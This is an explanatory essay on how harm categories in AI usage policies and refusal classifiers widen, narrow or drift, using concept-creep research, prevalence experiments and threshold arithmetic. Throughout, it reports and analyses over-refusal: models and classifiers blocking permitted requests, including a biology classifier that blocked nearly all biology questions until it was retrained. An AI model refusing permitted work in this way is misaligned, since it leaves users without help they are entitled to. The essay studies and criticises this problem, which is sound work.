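# Drift and expansion of harm categories in AI content policies and refusal classifiers

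## How a harm category becomes a refusal

A harm category is a named class of content or use that an AI company prohibits or restricts, such as self-harm, hate or weapons development. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic list these categories in a usage policy, which is a published set of rules for how customers may use their models. They train the models to refuse requests in these categories. They also run classifiers, which are separate models that score requests or answers for harm. A classifier that can block what it flags is called a refusal classifier.

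Drift means any change over time in what a harm category covers in practice, wider or narrower, announced or not. Psychologists have studied a related process outside AI since 2016, when Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts such as trauma, prejudice and bullying. His idea needs care when applied to AI companies, because a harm category there exists in several versions at once, which can come to cover different things: a sentence in a public policy, a set of internal instructions, labelled examples, a numerical score and a trained behaviour of the model.

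### From the policy text to the refusal

Self-harm is a convenient category to follow, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published a good deal about how they handle it.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating promotion or facilitation". This short public rule does not settle whether a novelist may ask for a scene about a suicide attempt, or whether a nurse may ask which doses of a drug are dangerous, so somebody has to decide such cases later.

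The company decides much of what a category covers at the second stage, when it writes a detailed definition, with examples, for the people who label its training data. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early moderation classifier. Its taxonomy, the list of harm categories and definitions that a classifier works from, defined self-harm as content that describes self-harm graphically or shows support for it. Labellers needed more detail, so OpenAI held regular calibration sessions to discuss ambiguous texts and texts on which outside labellers and its own auditors disagreed. It then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and more examples. Each rewrite settles how some borderline texts are labelled, but a customer who reads only the usage policy won't see the change.

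Even experts sometimes disagree about which responses are acceptable, and in those cases the boundary depends on whom the company asks. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists rated the model's answers on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide as desirable or undesirable. They agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

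In the third stage, labellers apply the instructions to actual texts, and the classifier learns from those labelled texts, not from the instructions. Texts about self-harm are scarce. Markov and colleagues found it in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. They added synthetic examples, which GPT-3 wrote from templates, and selected real prompts whose scores from the current classifier were high or most uncertain. Using one definition of self-harm, they trained the classifier on three sets of data and measured the area under its precision-recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a classifier finds more of the prohibited texts with fewer false alarms. The score was 0.063 with public data alone, 0.086 after they added 69,000 synthetic examples, and 0.621 after they added 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic. Classifiers with such different scores will flag very different messages,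 even when they are trained on the same definition.

A classifier of this sort returns a score, and at the fourth stage someone chooses the threshold above which it flags or blocks content. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, for outside developers screening text and images, lists separate scores between 0 and 1 for self-harm in general, a speaker's stated intent to self-harm, and instructions for it. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so developers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate. A developer who keeps the threshold at 0.5 for a year could end up catching different messages.

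Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service grades text about self-harm from 0 to 7, with a sample text for each level. "Oedipus stabbed his eyes in despair" is at level 2, a bereaved person who admits to thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice is at level 3, mockery of people who kill themselves is at level 4, and detailed instructions are at level 6. A customer who blocks everything from level 4 upwards blocks the mockery and the instructions but allows the bereaved person's message. A threshold of 2 blocks all four. Microsoft also offers a shortened scale that merges neighbouring levels. Levels 2 and 3 both become 2 on that scale, so no threshold can separate the line about Oedipus from the bereaved person's request for advice.

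A flag does not always lead to a refusal. Anthropic runs a self-harm classifier on Claude.ai that looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide, and it triggers a banner pointing to helplines. According to its published protocol, Anthropic also intends its detection systems to pick up users who want to help someone else in distress. These users do not violate Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which prohibits promoting, facilitating or glamorising self-harm. The classifier's category is deliberately wider than the policy's. Other safeguards do block or limit answers, but Anthropic tells users in the same policy that encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

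The fifth stage is the model's own trained refusal, which needs no classifier. Anthropic trains Claude by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers during training. Human feedback and data that the company generates from its own ideas about Claude's character determine what counts as appropriate. When Anthropic tested single messages that carried clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and the older Opus 4.1 97.2%, and neither refused more than 0.1% of benign requests. In longer conversations, the rates were 86% for Opus 4.5 and 56% for Opus 4.1. An appropriate response may be a clarifying question or a helpline number instead of a refusal. The boundary can also differ between users. OpenAI, for example, guides its models to take extra care over self-harm, body image and disordered eating with users who say at sign-up that they are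 under 18.

OpenAI changed the later stages for self-harm while leaving the first, its published policy, the same. The self-harm line in its *Usage policies* (2025), effective 29 October 2025, is identical to the November 2026 line, and the changelog lists no other version between them. But in May 2026, OpenAI changed its internal model policies and its training on suicide and self-harm, as it announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). ChatGPT now gives more weight to earlier messages, and in rare cases to short notes on earlier conversations, so it may refuse a request that would look ordinary on its own. In OpenAI's tests of long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its measure of safe responses improved by 50%.

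A harm category can drift even when the policy text stays the same, because drift concerns what the category covers in practice. ChatGPT may have refused a request in June that it would have answered in April. It is fair to read the policy text as having prohibited such requests all along, with ChatGPT only becoming better at spotting them, but the change in which requests are refused still counts as drift.

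A change in policy text is also weak evidence by itself that a model's behavior has changed. In October 2025, OpenAI revised its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, to ask for closer attention to indirect signals of self-harm risk. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that the models then in use did not yet fully reflect the revised text.

### Directions of drift

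Haslam's example of bullying shows that a concept can widen in more than one direction. According to an article in The Conversation, the Norwegian psychologist Dan Olweus, writing in the 1970s, counted harmful behaviour as bullying only if it was intentional, repeated and came from someone more powerful than the victim. Researchers later relaxed all three conditions, until a single act, an unintended act or an act by an equal could qualify. This is vertical expansion, in which a category comes to include milder cases of the same harm. The term also spread from children to adults in workplaces, from intimidation to shunning, and from face-to-face encounters to the internet, according to Fearnley and Habli's *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This is horizontal expansion, in which a category or a whole policy comes to include a different kind of harm or a new setting. In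 contraction, a category stops covering cases that it used to cover.

Anthropic's self-harm rule is arguably an example of vertical expansion. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) required customers not to "encourage or engage in any form of self-harm". Its *Usage Policy* (2024) covers facilitating or concealing self-harm, "including disordered eating and unhealthy or compulsive exercise". Too much exercise is much milder than what most people mean by self-harm. But the old rule already covered "any form" of self-harm, so Anthropic may have regarded the new words as a clarification. It is impossible to tell from the texts alone whether Claude began refusing requests for punishing training plans in June 2024.

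The evidence for horizontal expansion is clearer. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance on AI, meaning an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's real relationships or obligations, to its standard safety tests, which already covered self-harm. It also added psychosis, mania and isolated delusions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October version of the model avoided prohibited answers in 97.6% of cases on the new emotional reliance test, compared with 50.7% for the August version, which was released before the test existed. The comparison shows how a new category can turn answers that nobody had been scoring into failures, although the 50.7% does not describe ordinary use, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly.

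Harm categories can also contract, sometimes quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong abilities in biology, behind a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's written rules to exempt benign uses, produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related blocks fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results or symptoms should now mostly get through, while requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not. Anthropic described changes only to the steps from the detailed definition to the classifier, and mentioned none to the Usage Policy.

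### Counting the mistakes

Judging whether a boundary is in the right place requires counting errors on both sides of it. The false positive rate is the share of permitted requests that a model refuses or a classifier flags. The detection rate is the same share for prohibited requests. The table gives invented figures for one classifier tested at two thresholds on 100 permitted and 100 prohibited requests.

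| Requests | Flagged at a threshold of 0.8 | Flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | Name of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 permitted | 3 | 12 | False positive rate: 3%, then 12% |
| 100 prohibited | 80 | 95 | Detection rate: 80%, then 95% |

Lowering the threshold catches 15 more of the prohibited requests but also flags 9 more of the permitted ones. If the system blocks whatever it flags, the permitted requests it flags (3 at the higher threshold, 12 at the lower) are cases of over-refusal, which is refusing or blocking a request that the policy, properly read, allows. Over-refusal can be deliberate, as when Anthropic gave the biology classifier a safety margin by having it block a band of questions that were very likely harmless, because the company judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

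A test with equal numbers of prohibited and permitted requests makes the classifier look better than it would on real traffic, where prohibited requests are much rarer. Suppose that 0.04% of requests are prohibited, the share of prompts in which Markov and colleagues found self-harm. That is 40 in every 100,000. At the threshold of 0.8, the classifier catches 32 of them and also flags about 3,000 permitted requests, so roughly 99 flags in every 100 are mistaken. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches 6 more and adds about 9,000 mistaken flags. OpenAI made the same point about its mental health measurements by comparing them to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For rare harms, a small shift in the threshold can affect many ordinary users while hardly changing how much harm the system stops.

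Both rates also depend on who labeled the requests as permitted or prohibited. If a company widens its definition of self-harm and relabels 10 of the 100 permitted requests as prohibited, the false positive rate of an unchanged classifier may fall, because some requests it wrongly flagged now count as correctly flagged. A falling false positive rate is therefore weak evidence of a better classifier unless the labels stayed the same, and comparisons across years need a fixed set of requests and a fixed reading of the policy. OpenAI cautions that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and tools keep changing.

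The first question about any harm category is whether its boundary has moved in practice, and at which stage. If it has, the next questions are whether the category narrowed or widened, either to milder cases or to new kinds of harm, and whether the change had a good reason, such as a new danger or proof that the old boundary was blocking harmless requests. The last question is who moved it: the people who write the policy, the experts they consult, the labellers, the engineer who sets the threshold, or an outside party with an interest in where the boundary falls.

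## Theories of why harm concepts expand

Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, developed the theory of concept creep to describe changes in his own discipline. His 2016 paper begins with Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a US senator who complained in 1993 that Americans were "defining deviancy down", meaning that they had come to accept behaviour they once thought pathological. Haslam argued that psychologists had done the reverse, expanding their concepts of harm and disorder to include behaviour that earlier researchers would have found unremarkable. In *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus*, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2016) published long extracts from the paper with comments much more hostile to the trend than Haslam's own text.

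### Six concepts that widened

Haslam compared early and later definitions of bullying and five other concepts. The table shows how the other five widened. The DSM is the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, the handbook that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis.

| Concept | Earlier meaning | New kinds of case | Milder cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Physical or sexual harm, mainly by adults to children | Emotional abuse, neglect, behaviour between adults | Conduct that an outside observer might find innocuous |
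| Trauma | Physical injury to the brain | Psychological injury from a distressing event | Events that are neither life-threatening nor unusual |
| Mental disorder | Seven groups of conditions in the first DSM | Problems with sleep, eating, sex and learning | Less disabling variants, such as cyclothymia, a mild relative of bipolar disorder |
| Addiction | Physical dependence on a drug | Gambling, internet use | "Soft addictions", meaning habits with some cost in time or money |
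| Prejudice | Open hostility to another group, usually a racial one | Bias over sexuality, religion or appearance | Unease, unconscious associations, ambiguous slights |

A definition widens when it loses conditions, as the definition of trauma did. The third edition of the DSM (1980) counted an event as traumatic only if it would distress almost everyone and lay outside the usual range of human experience. Ordinary bereavement, chronic illness, business losses and marital conflict generally did not qualify. A later definition from a US government health agency covers any event or set of circumstances that a person experiences as physically or emotionally harmful or threatening, and that has lasting adverse effects. Haslam objected that a person now need only experience an event as harmful for it to count as trauma. His objection leaves out the requirement of lasting adverse effects, which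 is still demanding.

Across the six concepts, Haslam found that psychologists had become more sensitive to negative experiences, paid more attention to harmful inaction such as neglect, and relied more on the victim's own view of what had happened. The last change would cause trouble in an AI company, because a labeller who sees only a single message would have to guess at the feelings of the person it might hurt.

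### Proposed causes

Haslam's main explanation was a growing sensitivity to harm, which he linked to a liberal moral agenda. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) summarises two findings consistent with this explanation. A study of books published between 1900 and 2007 tracked the language of five kinds of moral concern, and only the language of harm rose steeply from about 1980. Surveys have also found that people who define bullying broadly tend to define trauma, prejudice and mental disorder broadly, and a general habit of defining everything broadly does not explain this. If the same pattern holds for the people who write and label harm categories at AI companies, a change in their general sensitivity to harm should broaden or narrow several categories at once.

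Haslam also suggested that as severe harm became rarer in Western countries, people applied old concepts to lesser threats. As open bigotry declined, for example, psychologists began to study subtler forms of racism. Laboratory researchers have found a similar tendency, prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as clear examples of it become rarer. Another of Haslam's explanations is that concepts compete for researchers' attention, and researchers apply the successful ones to new subjects. Research on school bullying flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, which may have made the concept attractive to people studying workplaces in the 1990s.

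Other explanations involve causes outside the concept. Fearnley and Habli point out that new phenomena need names, and that people often use an existing one, as with cyberbullying. Some people also broaden concepts on purpose. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for them, "opprobrium entrepreneurs".

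Several of these causes can operate together, but the evidence for each would differ. If new technology is the cause, we would expect a company to widen a category soon after it releases a product with new capabilities. If rarity is the cause, the widening should follow a fall in clear violations, even when the products have stayed the same. If the broadening is deliberate, it should have an identifiable sponsor who gains from it.

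Haslam did not regard expansion as good or bad in itself. Classing negligent parenting as abuse marks it as a problem that somebody should remedy, and classing compulsive gambling as an addiction opens the way to treatment. But broad concepts may trivialise severe harms, make people over-sensitive to minor ones, restrict what people feel able to say, and encourage them to divide the world into victims and villains. Haslam and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. People with broader concepts of mental disorder view seeking help more favourably, but in an experiment, people led to adopt a broader concept of trauma were more likely to report lasting effects from a disturbing video.

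Haslam wrote that each extension of the concept of prejudice was "arguably well justified", but readers have often taken his theory as an attack on over-sensitivity. Haidt used it to criticise American universities, where he thought the range of acceptable speech was shrinking. Haslam told the journalist Sophie McBain (2022), in *How “trauma” became a front in the culture war*, that he had not expected his paper to have much effect outside his discipline.

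### What the text studies found

Haslam chose his six concepts because they illustrated the pattern, so they are not evidence of how common it is. To test the theory more widely, his group and others turned to corpora, large collections of texts that a computer can search by date. Their two main measures are breadth and severity. To measure breadth, they use a language model to convert sentences containing a word into lists of numbers, then calculate how far apart those lists are on average. A word that appears in more varied sentences scores higher. To measure severity, they average volunteers' ratings of how unpleasant and how agitating the words within five places of the target word are. A falling score suggests that writers are applying the word to milder things.

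The clearest support comes from about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles published since 1970, in which the concepts of addiction, bullying and trauma all broadened. Writers came to associate addiction less with drugs and more with behaviour such as gaming. Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019) found in *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology* that harassment and trauma had shifted towards more psychological meanings and that bullying had spread to workplaces. The words around "trauma" in psychology abstracts also became less severe.

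Other concepts did not follow the theory. In *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023) expected the words around "anxiety" and "depression" to become milder between 1970 and 2018. Instead they became more severe, both in psychology abstracts and in a general collection of American books, journalism and broadcasts. This was partly because "anxiety" increasingly appeared near "disorder" and "symptom", which volunteers had rated as severe. The result doesn't rule out vertical expansion. If people start to describe ordinary worry in clinical language, the severity score will rise even though the concept now includes milder cases.

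Researchers outside Haslam's group also got mixed results. Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025), in *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, studied the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles published between 1970 and 2023. The severity score rose for "depression" but did not change significantly for "anxiety" or "trauma". The rise for "depression" disappeared once they controlled for how much each text was about mental health, so journalists may have written more about the illness and less about economic depressions, for example. The pooled severity score for names of specific disorders fell. But of the 19 names common enough to examine separately, 18 were stable and one became more severe, so the pooled decline may reflect a change in which disorders the newspaper covered. A company's overall refusal rate could mislead in the same way if its users began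 asking about different things.

The broadening in psychology abstracts may not be specific to harm concepts. Baes and colleagues measured "mental health", "mental illness" and a neutral comparison word, "perception", and all three broadened in the abstracts. In general American texts, "perception" broadened, "mental health" narrowed and "mental illness" showed no clear trend. Something about the abstracts, such as a growing variety of research topics, may have broadened many words at once. Haslam also proposed that broad concepts start in universities and the professions and then spread to the public. Vylomova and Haslam (2021), in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, compared the timing of changes in academic and general texts to test this. But Haslam and colleagues report that academic changes hardly ever came before matching public ones.

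The finding most relevant to AI policies comes from the DSM, the written rulebook for psychiatric diagnosis. Fabiano and Haslam pooled studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people under successive editions, from 1980 to 2013. They found no general loosening of the criteria, although critics had long accused the manual of turning normal life into illness. Some diagnoses did expand, including autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and some eating and substance use disorders. Haslam and colleagues suggest that adding new disorders may have widened psychiatric diagnosis more than loosening the criteria for old ones. Because the patients stayed the same while the rules changed, the pooled studies are much better evidence about what a rulebook covers than a count of word uses. An AI company could run an equivalent test by applying its old and new policies to a fixed set of requests.

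The corpus studies support concept creep for several terms in academic psychology, but they are evidence against a general law that harm concepts widen. Researchers can use the theory to identify possibilities to check for a particular harm category at an AI company.

### Has "safety" crept?

Fearnley and Habli apply the theory to AI and argue that the concept of safety itself has crept. They start from safety science, the engineering discipline of preventing accidents, which commonly defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They chose this definition because many researchers see AI safety as an extension of the engineering tradition, international standards for electronics and cars use it, and it is clear enough to measure later changes against.

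Measured against it, they find horizontal expansion to systemic injustice and existential risk. Systemic injustice covers harms such as discriminatory hiring algorithms and the erosion of democracy, which the UK government's AI Safety Institute included among its "safety-relevant" concerns. Existential risk covers human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation, perhaps because an advanced AI system escaped human control. They also find vertical expansion in harms to human health. Engineers traditionally worried about death, physical injury and severe psychological damage, but researchers now propose safety tests for effects on users' mood and emotional wellbeing.

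Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is progress, but they name benefits and costs. A broader concept encourages developers to examine more of the ways a system can do damage and how they interact. It may also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Once "safe" can mean many things, a developer has to specify which harms it has considered and for whom it has reduced them.

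The costs of broadening the term "AI safety" include disputes within the field over which harms belong to it and a risk of overload. The journalist Reed Albergotti compared broad AI safety to asking the US workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. When the term covers everything, companies can also pass off general improvements in a model as advances in safety, which critics call safetywashing.

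The result depends heavily on the baseline. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that other definitions exist, even in safety science. The European Network for AI Safety, which they quote, described AI safety in 2023 as safeguarding humanity from uncontrollable AI. By that baseline, existential risk is the original core and an industrial robot that breaks a worker's arm is the expansion. They also acknowledge in a footnote that they are comparing safety in general with AI safety, as well as earlier usage with later. Comparing engineers with AI researchers can show that the two groups use a word differently, but not that either group has changed its usage. Nearly all the statements about AI safety that they quote date from 2020 or later, so their evidence for change over time is thin.

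Existential risk is also an awkward example of creep, because extinction would be the most severe possible harm to human health and so is arguably already covered by the engineering definition. Fearnley and Habli reply, in effect, that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value, which differ in kind from injury.

Their vertical claim is stronger, because low mood is milder than trauma. But they point out that an effect that is mild for most people can be serious for vulnerable people. A rule that protects them may look like an extension to mild harms when its purpose is to prevent a severe one.

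The safest baseline for an AI content policy is an earlier document of the same type from the same company. A detailed classifier taxonomy from 2026 would look like an expansion of a one-line usage policy from 2023 even if the company's rules had not changed.

### Creep or learning?

Fearnley and Habli attribute much of the expansion to technology, which raises the question of whether it is creep. Emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, became possible only once chatbots existed. A rule against unacceptable risks to health would cover such dependence as soon as there was good evidence that it damaged people, without any change in the rule's meaning. Under Haslam's definition, this is still horizontal expansion, because the concept now applies to a new kind of case. His definition describes the range of a concept, not whether that range grew because the world changed, people learned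 something, or they merely relabelled what they already knew.

Haslam's examples include all of these. Cyberbullying was a new behaviour. Compulsive gambling was old, but calling it an addiction implied that it had been found to resemble drug dependence, which researchers could test. The case for "soft addictions" is weaker, since the habits were familiar and he considered them relatively harmless.

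New technology alone does not prove that a harm is new, however. People faked photographs long before deepfakes, so a separate category for deepfakes needs another reason, such as how easy to make or how convincing they have become.

### When an expansion is warranted

Haslam's balanced view of concept creep does not determine whether a particular expansion is a good idea. Four criteria help in judging that: evidence of harm, a proportionate response, stated reasons and reversibility.

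Evidence should show that the newly covered content leads to harm and that refusing to provide it would prevent some of that harm. Refusing to state a drug's dangerous doses, for example, may prevent very little harm if they are printed on the leaflet in every packet. A company can't wait for victims before it restricts help with biological weapons, but it can test whether its model gives people abilities they would otherwise lack. The more a company relies on such indirect evidence, the more it needs to be able to reverse the restriction.

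A response is proportionate when it matches the severity and likelihood of the harm. Haslam described how several US states wrote an expanded concept of bullying into law. Critics warned that schools might have to report and investigate everything from playground teasing to aggravated assault. The problem came from applying one response to cases of very different severity. An AI company has more choices, including a helpline banner, a partial answer, a refusal and a ban. If it extends a category to milder cases, it should normally respond to them more mildly.

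If a company states its reasons, outsiders can check the first two criteria. The safety cases that Fearnley and Habli discuss are a useful model, because they require a developer to explain why it prioritised some risks over others and how it made the trade-offs. A page might be enough for a change to a harm category. It would give the old and new wording, the evidence, examples of requests that the company will treat differently, and the users who will be worse off. It would also have to cover changes to labelling instructions and thresholds.

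A company can reverse an expansion if it decides in advance what finding would lead it to narrow the category again, and then looks for that finding. This takes deliberate effort, because once the model declines to answer, nobody learns what the user would have done with the answer. The company therefore needs people to review a sample of blocked requests. Anthropic's quick reversal on biology questions shows that this is practical.

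The same criteria apply when a company narrows a harm category. If it stops restricting a kind of content, it should have evidence that the restriction prevented little harm or blocked too much legitimate use, and it should be ready to restore the restriction.

### Blocking more under the same definition

A classifier can begin to block more requests without any change in what a category means. Suppose that it estimates the probability *p* that a request is prohibited. If the company flags the request, it risks a false flag, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false. If it lets the request through, it risks a miss, with an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_false, which rearranges to:

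*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

A company that considers a miss 9 times as bad as a false flag should set its threshold for flagging requests at 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If it comes to consider a miss 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.01. This calculation assumes that correct decisions do no harm and that the probabilities are accurate, so that about 10 in every 100 requests scored at 0.10 are prohibited. Classifier scores often need adjusting before they can be used as probabilities.

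The following invented figures show the effect on 10,000 requests.

| Requests | Probability that each is prohibited | Expected number prohibited | Result at 0.10 | Result at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 900 | 3% | 27 | Allowed | Flagged |
| 100 | 40% | 40 | Flagged | Flagged |

At the lower threshold, the classifier catches 67 of the 76 prohibited requests instead of 40, but its false flags rise from 60 to 933. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much weight a missed request gets relative to a false flag. At 99 to 1, missing the extra 27 requests would count as much as 2,673 false flags, more than the 873 added, so the lower threshold is better. At 9 to 1, missing them would count as much as only 243, so the higher threshold is better. A user whose harmless request falls in the middle row would see the category as wider, although every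 labeller would still define it as before.

The formula also shows how vertical expansion can cause overblocking. If missing a mild case is about as bad as a false flag, the threshold for mild cases should be 0.5. A company that adds mild cases to a category but keeps a threshold of 0.01, chosen for the worst cases, will block requests that have only a small chance of causing mild harm.

A classifier with up-to-date probabilities should become more permissive as harm becomes rarer, which is the opposite of the effect in Haslam's account. Suppose that a phrase is 50 times as common in prohibited requests as in permitted ones. If 1% of all requests are prohibited, a request containing the phrase has about a 34% chance of being prohibited. If the share falls to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 5%. With a threshold of 10%, the classifier would flag the request in the first case but allow it in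 the second. If a category widens after violations decline, something other than this calculation is responsible.

A company may have good reason to give misses more weight. As models become more capable in biology, for instance, a single miss could do more damage. But the weight may also rise because misses are easier to notice than false flags. A miss can lead to a victim, a news story or a lawsuit, whereas a person who is mistakenly refused may just rephrase the question or give up. Suppose a miss is 9 times as bad as a false flag, but the company notices every miss and only one in 11 false flags. It will then act as though a miss were 99 times as bad and set its threshold at 0.01 instead of 0.10, even though no one chose to be stricter.

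There are reasons to doubt this hypothesis. Many misses are invisible too, because people who get harmful help have no reason to report it. Some false flags are very visible, especially when they affect paying customers who know their field and complain. The effect depends on which kind of mistake the people who set the threshold hear about more often, and that probably differs between categories. Biologists who are wrongly refused are likely to complain, while people wrongly refused an answer about suicide or sex may prefer to say nothing. The hypothesis therefore predicts more lasting over-refusal on topics like suicide and sex than on biology.

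Tests on fixed requests could also distinguish a lower threshold from a change in what a harm category means. A request for a punishing exercise plan is clear but mild, so a model that starts to refuse it has probably adopted a wider definition of self-harm. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix is ambiguous, because most people ask it to stay safe but a few may not. If a company's labels for both requests stay the same but its classifier starts to block the cleaning question, a lower threshold is the more likely explanation. Under the visibility hypothesis, such blocks should increase after a publicised miss and fall once the company starts to count its false flags.

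## Experiments on how people and models apply a harm definition

Haslam suggested that people broaden a concept of harm as severe cases become rarer. Researchers can test this in a laboratory, where they control how many clear cases each person sees.

### When clear cases become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each dot was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the scale throughout. For the other, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. The first group judged the last 200 dots much as they had judged the first 200. The second group began to call dots in the middle of the scale blue, although they had earlier said the same colours were not blue.

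Six more studies varied the procedure or the thing that people judged.

| People analysed | Question | Share from the blue, threatening or unethical part of the scale | Variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Is this dot blue? | 50% to 6% | Basic version | More mid-scale dots called blue |
| 39 | Same | 50% to 6% | Warning that blue dots would become rarer | More mid-scale dots called blue |
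| 91 | Same | 50% to 6% | Some told to be consistent, some also offered a bonus | More mid-scale dots called blue in every group |
| 37 | Same | 50% to 6% | Gradual fall for some, sudden for others | No significant difference between the two |
| 22 | Same | 6% to 50% | Blue dots became more common | Fewer mid-scale dots called blue |
| 48 | Is this person a threat? | 50% to 6% | Computer-generated faces | More mid-scale faces called threats |
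| 84 | Should researchers be allowed to do this study? | 33% to 4% | Short written proposals | More ambiguous proposals rejected |

In the last study, students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 written proposals. This is the closest of the studies to content moderation because the students judged text. Online volunteers had already rated how acceptable each proposal was. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching but is described as a remedy for it. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. The abstract calls these ambiguous proposals "innocuous", which overstates the result.

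Levari and colleagues reported the size of the shift as curves and as coefficients from a statistical model, and gave no percentage for how many more dots people called blue. The coefficients can be compared within the study of instructions and bonuses, where a larger one means that a group's judgements changed more relative to the stable group. The coefficient was 22.0 for people with no special instruction, 27.8 for people told to give the same colour the same answer each time, and 15.3 for people given both that instruction and the chance of a bonus. By this measure, the instruction alone did not help, but with the bonus the shift was about 30% smaller than with no special instruction. The bonus was small, $10 for the five most consistent participants, and a larger one might have reduced the shift further.

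Whether the shift is a mistake depends on the task. Levari and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objectively correct point at which purple becomes blue, and they think a shopper is right to accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out. But a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. A harm category in a content policy is more like the legal category of assault, since customers expect the same request to get the same treatment next month.

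Gilbert said in a Harvard press release, carried by Medical Xpress (2018), that knowing about the effect was not enough to prevent it. He said institutions might need a mechanism to guard against it, but at the time nobody knew what would work.

### Feedback can reverse the effect

Researchers had known for decades that people searching for things such as weapons in luggage tend to miss a larger share of them as they become rarer. Levari and colleagues found the opposite. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that the difference lay in whether people learned of their mistakes. They repeated the dot task online, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, and analysed the answers of 51 people. Each person did the task once with feedback after every answer on whether it was right, and once without. People widened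 their concept of blue without feedback but narrowed it with feedback, sometimes rejecting even the bluest dots.

Lyu and colleagues proposed an explanation for both results. People who get no feedback notice that they keep answering "not blue", suspect that they have become too strict about what counts as blue, and compensate by saying "blue" more often. People who get feedback learn that most of their errors are now false alarms and become more cautious about saying "blue". In a pilot, the category narrowed about twice as much with feedback as it widened without it (1.2 standard deviations against 0.6).

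Their second experiment is more relevant to written policies because they gave 48 people written definitions of two invented kinds of shape, one rounded and one bumpy, with examples of each. People who started without feedback still widened their concept of the rounded shape when it became rare, but people who had just done the task with feedback did not. A definition with examples therefore did not always prevent this widening, though recent practice with correct answers seemed to help. The definitions were for simple shapes, however, and a detailed policy might constrain people more.

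Professionals may also behave differently from volunteers. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment by Growns and Kukucka in which fingerprint examiners became more cautious as matches became rare when they received feedback, but did not shift in either direction without it.

According to Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Levari showed in 2022 that the widening shrinks or disappears if more extreme examples of the rare category appear at the same time. This result fits a proposed explanation, range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item by its place between the extremes they have seen and by its rank among recent items. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports two further experiments that reproduced the colour effect. Range-frequency theory predicted the size of the effect, but so did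 a rival model.

Albrecht and Spektor also point to studies in which people widened their judgements of women's body size but not men's, a difference that a purely automatic process would not explain. The evidence is now fairly strong for colour but much thinner for ethical judgements of text, since the proposal study involved 84 students at one university. The 2018 paper has been nominated on a website for replication projects, and FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* entry asks for collaborators.

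### What this predicts for labellers

As models improve, blatant violations should become rarer among the answers that labellers check. Judging by the experiments, labellers who get no feedback will then start to mark borderline answers as violations, and the category will widen without anyone rewriting its definition.

Such a shift would also hide some of the improvement. Suppose labellers check 1,000 answers, of which 200 are blatant violations and 300 are borderline. They mark all the blatant violations and 20% of the borderline answers, so they report 260 violations. A year later there are 50 blatant violations and 300 borderline answers, but the labellers now mark 40% of the borderline ones. They report 170 violations, a fall of 35%. By their original standard, they would have reported 110, a fall of 58%. If the company trains its next classifier on these labels, the classifier will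 learn the wider boundary too.

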